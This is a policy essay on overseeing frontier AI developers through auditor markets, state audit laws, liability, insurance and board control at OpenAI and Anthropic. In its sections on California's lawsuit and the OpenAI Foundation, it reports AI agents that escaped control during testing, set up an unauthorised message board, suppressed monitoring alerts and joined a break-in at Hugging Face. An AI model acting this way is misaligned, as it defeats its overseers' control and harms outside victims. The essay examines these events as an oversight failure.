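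The scheme is a response to dispersed knowledge. Officials need to know what result they want and whether they are getting it, while specialists closer to the work supply the methods. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough top engineers to invent those methods. AI companies have the engineers but direct them towards company goals. A compulsory market would give independent firms a reason to invest in better ways of overseeing AI. Several countries could also license the same private regulator, each requiring it to meet that country's goals, so a developer would face fewer sets of rules.

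Ball takes much of his proposal from Hadfield and Clark but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies after checking their technical competence and their independence from industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Lawmakers could add numerical targets once there is enough data on real harms.

Developers would join because certification protects them from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so it probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a claim over the Hugging Face break-in. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller claims, for example those involving less than $500 million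 of property damage. For larger claims, a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise.

### Whether competition raises standards

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must meet the government's target to keep its licence. This works only if the government notices when a regulator falls short. It could do so for self-driving cars by comparing thousands of accidents, but serious incidents at frontier developers are much rarer.

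Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of a serious incident at 1 per cent a year for each of its clients, while a lax one lets it rise to 3 per cent. If each has three clients, the careful regulator has an 86 per cent chance of going five years without an incident, and the lax one has a 63 per cent chance. The government could therefore learn little from a clean record, but the developers would soon find out which regulator asked fewer questions.

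Competition can even lower standards when nobody checks the quality of the work. The factories in the Gujarat trial used 42 audit firms in its first year, and the going price was too low to pay for the measurements. Credit rating agencies face similar pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite 2008 as a warning, when rating agencies were legally protected from the consequences of their errors and had no formal government oversight.

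Ball tries to deter developers from choosing a lax body. If the commission finds that a body ignored one client's failings, it can revoke the body's licence, and all the body's clients then lose their protection from lawsuits. Even a well-behaved developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body known for leniency.

That reason may not be strong enough. Suppose the legal protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and a lenient body saves it $40 million a year by not insisting on an extra month of testing. The developer will choose the lenient body unless it thinks the chance of revocation is above 8 per cent a year. The threat also becomes less credible as more developers choose the same body. If four of the five largest used one body, revoking that body's licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A commission might well hesitate,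 so developers could be safer sharing a lenient body than using one alone. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so the commission would have to deal with ordinary leniency when it reviewed each licence.

Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. A private regulator needs several clients so that it can afford to lose one. With five frontier developers and three private regulators, most regulators would have one or two clients, and losing one could halve their income. Hadfield and Clark also see an advantage in having a government supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, but supervising three regulators may be no easier than supervising five developers.

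A market in private regulators could still help, because they would have a reason to report rivals that cheat and could pay salaries that governments can't. Ball also expects large corporate customers to value a certificate, which would encourage developers to choose a respected regulator. But the certificate would also have to cover harm to strangers, and customers have little reason to demand that.

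### Where an audit is compulsory

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Two laws that California passed in 2026 regulate the auditors instead.

| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | What changes for auditors |
|---|---|---|
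| Illinois: SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yes, every year, for major frontier developers | Creates a guaranteed demand for independent audits |
| California: SB 813, signed 9 September 2026 | No | They can apply for official status as an independent verification organisation |
| California: AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | No | From January 2029, they must register before they audit compliance with state law |
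| California: Executive Order N-9-26, signed 18 September 2026 | No | The state must publish the criteria for official status by May 2027 and open the register that year |

Connecticut has opted for a pilot, and the federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it doesn't yet compel anyone to do anything.

SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal, and the two have a common origin. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. At that stage, the bill would have created a state commission, as Ball suggested. Under the final law, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, will decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

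According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. It must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity, among other things. The list concerns the auditor's conduct and doesn't mention how often its clients' models cause harm. California therefore avoids having to judge auditors by rare disasters, but it gives up the main test of an auditor's quality in a regulatory market.

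The law allows the developer to pay the IVO at market rates, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay only for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year, so the audit firm in the opening example has the same $10 million at stake. The Gujarat trial removed this incentive to please the client by taking the choice of auditor away from the factories.

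California also gives developers much less reason to take part than Ball would. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can't know in advance how much an audit will help. An audit could also find faults that the developer then fails to fix. A legal summary from Mondaq (2026) advises investors to look at such unresolved findings when they judge a company's exposure to lawsuits. A developer that expects an audit to find faults may therefore prefer not to ask for one.

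AB 1405 applies to more auditors, but only when they audit the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking whether a developer followed the safety framework it must publish in California would probably have to register. METR's study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research probably wouldn't count as such an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that people will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and that an auditor may not punish its employees for whistleblowing. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general.

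The executive order could lead to stronger rules. Besides bringing forward deadlines, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. He also asked about extending incident reports to any loss of control, which could mean that developers also have to report attacks that injure nobody.

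### Ties other than fees

Some evaluators now working with frontier developers, such as METR, avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee, so a developer can't threaten to withhold payment. But the developer can still refuse them access next time, and that pressure can affect evaluators even when no fee is at stake. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting.

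An evaluator may also have ties to a developer's rival. Anthropic was among the investors when Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's outside assessors, raised $50 million in 2025. OpenAI might reasonably worry that its secrets could reach Anthropic, and readers might wonder whether the investment affects what Goodfire publishes about either company. Nothing suggests that it has, but a rule that covered only who paid for the audit would not apply to this investment.

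Large consulting firms have many more staff than METR but also more business to protect. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train on Anthropic's Claude models and help other companies use them. If Accenture audited Anthropic and found Claude unsafe, it would damage a product that part of its consulting business depends on. The reforms in Gujarat wouldn't remove this conflict, because Accenture would still want to sell its work with Claude even if the state chose it at random and paid it from a central pool.

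AB 1405 forbids an auditor to carry out a covered audit if a business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its objectivity. On an ordinary reading, this should stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic. But California hasn't yet had to apply the rule, and a consulting firm could argue that it keeps its auditors separate from its sales staff. If the state accepts that argument, the rule will exclude very few firms. If the state rejects it, many large firms that sell AI services may be unable to audit the companies whose models they use, leaving most of the work to small specialists such as METR and Apollo Research.

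After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, to limit conflicts of interest. A similar rule for AI would make a firm choose between auditing a developer and building a business on that developer's models.

### Ways to make auditors independent

Developers could pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its auditor directly. This need not be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If five large developers split a $10 million fund equally, each would pay $2 million, a twentieth of what a month's delay costs the developer in the release example. But a common fund isn't enough if developers still choose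 their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expect that factories would have kept shopping for favourable reports if the trial had changed only who paid the auditors.

Requiring developers to change auditors regularly doesn't solve this either. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years with the same factory, but a firm known for leniency could still attract other factories. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation during the debate on Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress left it out of the act.

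If the government assigned the auditor, auditors could no longer win work through a reputation for leniency. Assignment requires enough auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the trial could use. But an AI evaluator that understands biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents, so the government might find only two or three candidates for each task. Developers would also have good reason to object to some candidates, such as a firm in which a rival had invested. The government could let a developer strike one name from a short list, as parties to an arbitration often do, and then choose at random from the rest.

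The government could also employ the auditors itself, so that they wouldn't depend on developers for their income. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because it thought the state's own inspections had failed. Hadfield and Clark add that industry can capture public regulators through lobbying, professional ties and control of the information regulators need. A government can recruit skilled testers, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, but the institute had no power to stop GPT-6 Astra's release.

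A small state team might be most useful for checking private auditors' work. In the opening example, an auditor no longer gains by lying once the chance of exposure passes 20 per cent. A team that always recognised a false report could therefore remove the incentive to lie by repeating slightly more than a fifth of all audits, chosen at random. This would take far fewer staff than doing every audit. A team that recognised only half of the false reports would have to repeat more than two-fifths.

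An individual auditor may still hope for a job at the company she is auditing. Frontier developers can pay far more than a nonprofit or a government, so the prospect of a job may influence her more than her firm's fee does. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. According to CalMatters, the final version forbids them to seek or accept one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer as soon as her work on the audit ends.

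The law is stricter about people moving from a developer to an audit firm. Mondaq reports that an audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit. Ball suggests further limits for his private bodies, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the board and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. All such rules can exclude or deter capable auditors, because the people best able to audit a frontier model are often those who have built one or would like to. A 12-month wait would probably discourage some good candidates, unless the audit firm or a public fund paid them during it.

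Choosing auditors for developers also makes sense only where audits are compulsory. Gujarat could close a factory that didn't submit an audit, yet about three in ten of the factories in the trial submitted nothing in a given year, and the reforms didn't significantly change that share. In California, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the audit. Illinois has already made audits compulsory for major frontier developers, so it could add random assignment and repeat checks without having to persuade developers to take part. A state that doesn't want to compel audits would need someone else with a reason to examine developers closely, such as an insurer that must pay for the damage if it misjudges the risk.

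## Liability and compulsory insurance

An insurer has a reason to examine a developer closely only if the law makes the developer pay for the harm it causes. Liability also gives the developer a reason to use its own knowledge to compare the cost of each precaution with the damages it expects to avoid. A court gets involved only after something has gone wrong, so nobody outside the developer has to estimate the cost of a delay or the chance of an incident beforehand.

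*Liability for Accidents*, a 2005 survey by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, compares strict liability with negligence. Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the best x. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. If the court sets due care at the best x, the company will take exactly that much, because it then owes nothing and would gain nothing by doing more.

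### What a court must know under each rule

Strict liability and negligence lead developers to take the same care only if courts make no mistakes, and courts have more chances to make mistakes under negligence. Both rules require a court to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, but negligence also requires it to determine how much care the developer took and how much it should have taken.

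In the release decision from the first section, another month of work would cost the company $40 million and cut the chance of an incident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. After an incident, a court applying strict liability only has to find that the agent did $5 billion of damage to other people. A court applying negligence also has to know what the month would have cost and how far it would have lowered the risk. If the company's expert persuades the court that the risk would have fallen by only half a percentage point, the court will conclude that releasing on schedule was reasonable. The victims will then get nothing, and a company that expects this outcome has no reason to wait.

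A court also can't require care it can't observe, such as how hard the testers looked for failures. Strict liability still encourages such care, because the company pays for an accident however careful it was. It also affects how often a company does something risky. Suppose an experiment with AI agents is worth $2.5 million to a developer, needs $1 million of safeguards, and even with them causes other people an expected loss of $2 million. Under negligence, a developer that pays for the safeguards makes $1.5 million from each experiment and will run as many as it can, although each one leaves society $500,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose money on each experiment and would stop.

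American courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. An essay in Noema explains that AI developers are generally liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions against misbehaving agents are old enough to be well established, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own files. Some plaintiffs claim both negligence and strict liability, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

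### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier developers know more than any regulator about their own models, customers and costs, which favours liability, but they may know little about failures that nobody has seen yet. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case in which each company knows its own circumstances and the regulator knows about a risk factor that affects every company. If companies underestimate that factor, they take too little care under liability alone, and the regulator can correct this with a safety standard. For example, a regulator that received incident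 reports from every developer might learn how often agents escape from a common type of test environment before any one developer did.

Liability also works badly if victims don't sue. In the release example, the extra month reduces the company's own expected losses by $10 million and everyone else's by $100 million. If the company is strictly liable but victims recover their losses only a fraction q of the time, the month is worth 10 + 100q million dollars to the company, which exceeds the $40 million cost of waiting only if q is above 30 per cent. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and OpenAI accepted responsibility, but a smaller victim might never notice an intrusion or find out whose agent was behind it. Governments have sued most readily over harm to people they can identify. The Associated Press reports that at least eight American states had already sued OpenAI over its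 chatbot's effects on users, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued it over a school shooting.

Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. These costs arise only when somebody has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to pay to check careful companies too. Relying on liability therefore saves a lot of money when there are millions of drivers to check. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting them regularly would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

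### A developer that cannot pay

Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year.

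A precaution that halves the risk saves society $50 million a year, but under strict liability it saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer would reject it at a price of $8 million. Under negligence, the developer might accept it, because if a court would treat the precaution as due care, spending $8 million could avoid its entire $10 million in expected annual liability. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that negligence reduces the problem in this way. It doesn't remove the problem, because at $20 million the developer would refuse the precaution under either rule, even though it would still save society more than it cost.

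Not every frontier developer is in this position. The relevant figure is the total the owners could lose, including the value of future profits. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, for example, its owners would lose more than $1 trillion if a disaster destroyed the company. The problem is worse for a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model, and for harms larger than any company's value.

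Shavell points out that a company that can't pay for an accident may still be able to pay a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer in the example could easily afford $100 million a year, but someone would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, the same problem as with the charges in the second section. The state could also threaten managers with prison or regulate safety directly.

In Shavell's model, combining a minimum safety standard with liability is usually best. The regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability, because companies that pose larger risks will exceed it to avoid paying damages. But if victims rarely sue or companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, no company exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing. For frontier AI, this suggests relying more on liability for a coding agent's everyday mistakes and more on regulation for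 catastrophes.

### How an insurer would influence a release

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers choose and pay their auditors. If the developer in the release example had to insure itself against the $5 billion of harm to others, a premium that just covered expected claims would be $150 million for a release on schedule and $50 million for a release a month later. The delay would cost the developer $40 million but save it $100 million on the premium. Even a developer that was certain its model was harmless would wait, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

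The insurer could also refuse to pay for damage done by agents that the developer had left unmonitored, and could send engineers to check the monitoring. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that insurers act as private regulators because lower risks let them offer lower premiums and win customers, and because once they have sold a policy, they save money on every claim they prevent. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how their customers drive. Refusing coverage is a weaker tool than inspection, because it worries only a developer with enough money to fear the uncovered loss. If the developer can't pay, the victims bear that loss.

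An insurer should be a stricter judge than an auditor because it risks its own capital. The audit firm in the previous section could gain $10 million by hiding a fault. If an insurer missed a fault that raised the risk from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, it would charge $50 million for a policy with expected claims of $150 million. But developers would also choose their insurers, and an insurer could attract them by asking fewer questions. Claims would be rare, so the managers who sold the policy might collect their bonuses and leave before the first claim.

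Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect of compulsory insurance on how careful companies are depends on whether insurers can observe their care. In one of his examples, a person with $100,000 could cause $1 million of harm. Lowering the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected losses. If he has $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see how careful he is, the same precaution also cuts his premium by $500. If the insurer can't see it, his premium stays the same, and the insurance may cover losses he would otherwise have paid. Insurance can then make people less careful, and Shavell notes in his survey that banning it can sometimes be better than requiring it.

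### What insurers can see and what they can pay

Advocates of AI insurance often cite the history of fire insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick, spread methods of preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. An insurer can check whether a house is made of brick more easily than it can check how well people do their work. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power company that trains its operators less carefully because its insurer can't judge the training. An insurer would probably also find it hard to judge how well a developer searches for faults in its models.

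CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers currently can't tell which AI models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. This concerns businesses that use AI more than developers, but it shows how far insurers are from inspecting a frontier developer. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security, which would have let them reduce the risk as well as price it.

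Google offers AI insurance to its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. It also quotes the view that compulsory audits would help insurers offer clearer cover, because someone independent would have verified the risk. Insurance would therefore not replace auditors, but it could make them more independent if the insurer chose and paid them, because the insurer would lose money by accepting a false report.

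Insurers would also have few past losses to learn from. Like the government in a regulatory market, an insurer could learn little from a few years without an incident. That record would hardly help it decide whether to charge $50 million or $250 million for $5 billion of cover.

Losses from AI may also come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payments will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them together, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs far more capital to survive that year, and without it the insurer is judgment-proof too.

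Insurers usually cap their cover, which limits what a compulsory policy can achieve. Suppose the developer with $100 billion had to buy $10 billion of cover. A fair premium against the $1 trillion disaster would be $1 million a year, so the developer's expected cost would rise only from $10 million to $11 million, still far below the expected harm of $100 million. The insurer would also pay for a $5 billion incident, which the developer could have paid for itself. If the insurer couldn't observe how careful the developer was, the policy would make the developer less careful about moderate harms and hardly more careful about catastrophes.

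Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that a separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay them a regular fee. The investors could lose their money if a defined catastrophe happened. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. The money would be available when needed, but investors would find the risk as hard to estimate as insurers do.

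Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers itself and charge them according to their risk. Participation would be compulsory for developers that train models above a set threshold. A government can cover a much larger loss than an insurer can, but to set the charges it would have to assess each developer's risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout also accepts that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster.

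### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits could add to what insurers and regulators know. Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that litigation rewards people for finding out how an accident could have been prevented, even if investigating beforehand wasn't worthwhile for them. Everyone else can then use what they find. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could produce such knowledge about OpenAI's testing.

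The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during training and experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. On this account, the attack was foreseeable and OpenAI's assurances of strict control misled the public. The state's unfair competition claim covers those assurances and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues in its public nuisance claim that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To decide that claim, the court would have to weigh harms against benefits, much as it would in a negligence case.

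California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it return money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and fine each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack would bring the total to $3.5 million. A million violations, perhaps one for each person misled, would bring it to $5 billion, so the total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the penalty for each one.

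To calculate the profits from hasty testing, the court would need to know what the time saved was worth. OpenAI would have reason to give a low figure in court and a high one to a regulator that wanted to delay a release. A court order could change OpenAI's testing directly, but the judge would have to decide what testing is adequate and check that OpenAI complied, much as a regulator would.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. There is some evidence that the problem is shared. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*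 (2026) notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If no company takes a precaution, it is hard to prove that the precaution is well established. This could help OpenAI against a charge of carelessness, but less against the claim that it misled people about its own safeguards.

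If the case continues, the state can use discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's office, which complains of thin answers to its subpoenas, could then ask for the warnings from the weeks before the attack, the names of those who saw them, the approvals for testing without safeguards, and the records on the 80 losses of control. If OpenAI refused, a judge could order it to answer and punish it for disobeying.

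Discovery can also bring together facts known to different people. In the release example, lawyers could question both the engineer who saw the agent borrow a password and her colleague in sales who knew about the hospital. Having promised their employer confidentiality generally wouldn't excuse them from answering. The lawyers would still need to figure out whom to ask. The process can take years, a judge may keep trade secrets sealed, and the two sides may settle before the public learns anything.

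The prospect of discovery can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. OpenAI gave the state its count of losses of control, and Bonta now uses that count against the company. He also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that sees this may search its logs less thoroughly, or have its lawyers run the search to try to keep the results confidential.

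## Boards, nonprofit control and internal audit

A board of directors can demand any document from managers without filing a lawsuit, question an engineer who saw an AI agent use someone else's password, and order another month of testing before anyone has been harmed. If the chief executive refuses, the board can usually dismiss him. The board can also intervene in almost any decision the company makes, whereas a regulator can act only where a law gives it authority.

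Directors still have to know what to ask for, and most of them work part-time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as another principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but it gets its information from executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In the release example, the chief executive could truthfully report that testers had found a minor access fault and that sales staff expected a busy launch, and the directors would have no reason to ask about a hospital.

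Directors sometimes don't ask questions even when they are confused. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, warns that new directors tend to assume their experienced colleagues understand a badly explained point, while the experienced ones don't want to admit they are confused too. His example in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its managers set up separate entities to cover the company's losses if its share price fell, but funded them almost entirely with Enron shares, so the protection would have lost its value when Enron needed it. Strine thinks the directors would have noticed this flaw if they had made managers explain, step by step, how the scheme would work.

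### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, whose investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On 17 November, the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Schuett cites a report that the directors believed he had withheld important information and even lied, but warns that many details were not public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

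Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that depended on the company's survival. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft couldn't outvote the directors, but it could offer the staff jobs. If the board had kept to its decision, it might have controlled a company with hardly any employees. The board had also told the staff very little about its reasons. Evidence it could show them might have won it more support, though Schuett thinks it is hard to say whether better internal auditing would have changed anything.

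A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The crisis therefore shows how hard it can be to replace a popular chief executive. It is weaker evidence on whether a board can delay a dangerous model, because employees lose much less from a delay than from a chief executive's removal and so have less reason to revolt.

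### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

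OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In return, both attorneys general obtained commitments, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

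The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, but its control comes from special shares, known as Class N, that give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Before it agrees to a change of control or a material reduction in those rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

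On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and deploys its models, and a contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In the release decision from the first section, it could order the extra month whatever the delay cost.

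The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives any safety information its directors receive. If managers haven't told the directors about an incident, he won't learn of it this way either.

The Foundation could also use company resources to build its own investigative team. The company must give it the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

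### How the Foundation has used its powers

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, published an assessment of how OpenAI had kept these commitments. Its best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. That could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that caused them little inconvenience. The coalition doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

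It is more critical of what happened before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' unauthorised message board in May. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

The coalition could not establish whether anybody told the committee about these events. The committee needs better information if it was not told, since it then had no chance to act before the harm. If it was told, it let the tests continue, and the problem is its judgement or its willingness to intervene. The commitments also mention halting releases but not internal tests, although a committee that oversees development could reasonably claim power over both.

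The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive when the assessment appeared. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

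The committee also lacked an up-to-date standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and set out no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but it classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity before doing so. In August, it said it would update the framework.

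Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves to replace that board. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter would serve only the Foundation. In July, it instead appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both of which are business customers of OpenAI.

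A few days after the latest evidence in the assessment, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. His appointment fulfils the promise if he stays off the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

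Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI on 20 commitments. It considers five met and presumes another eight are met, mostly because nothing public suggests a breach. It calls three potentially broken: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. The other four are partly met or still unclear. A breach of the safety commitment is the hardest to prove, because directors who care only about the mission can still make a serious mistake.

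Much of the evidence needed to settle these questions is private, including the contract that defines the committee's approval right. Not For Private Gain's *november update* from 2025 notes that "safety and security issues" include all the committee's decisions, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly what else the phrase covers.

OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the break-in. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the company did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety practices, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. OpenAI must also give the public a yearly report on its mission, which could include what the committee knew and did.

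### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board but no direct power over its models. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said its board had chosen the first trustees, and that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They vote as a unit through a single Class T share, which they can't sell and which pays them nothing.

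Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's trust elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board's seats, but can't itself dismiss Dario Amodei.

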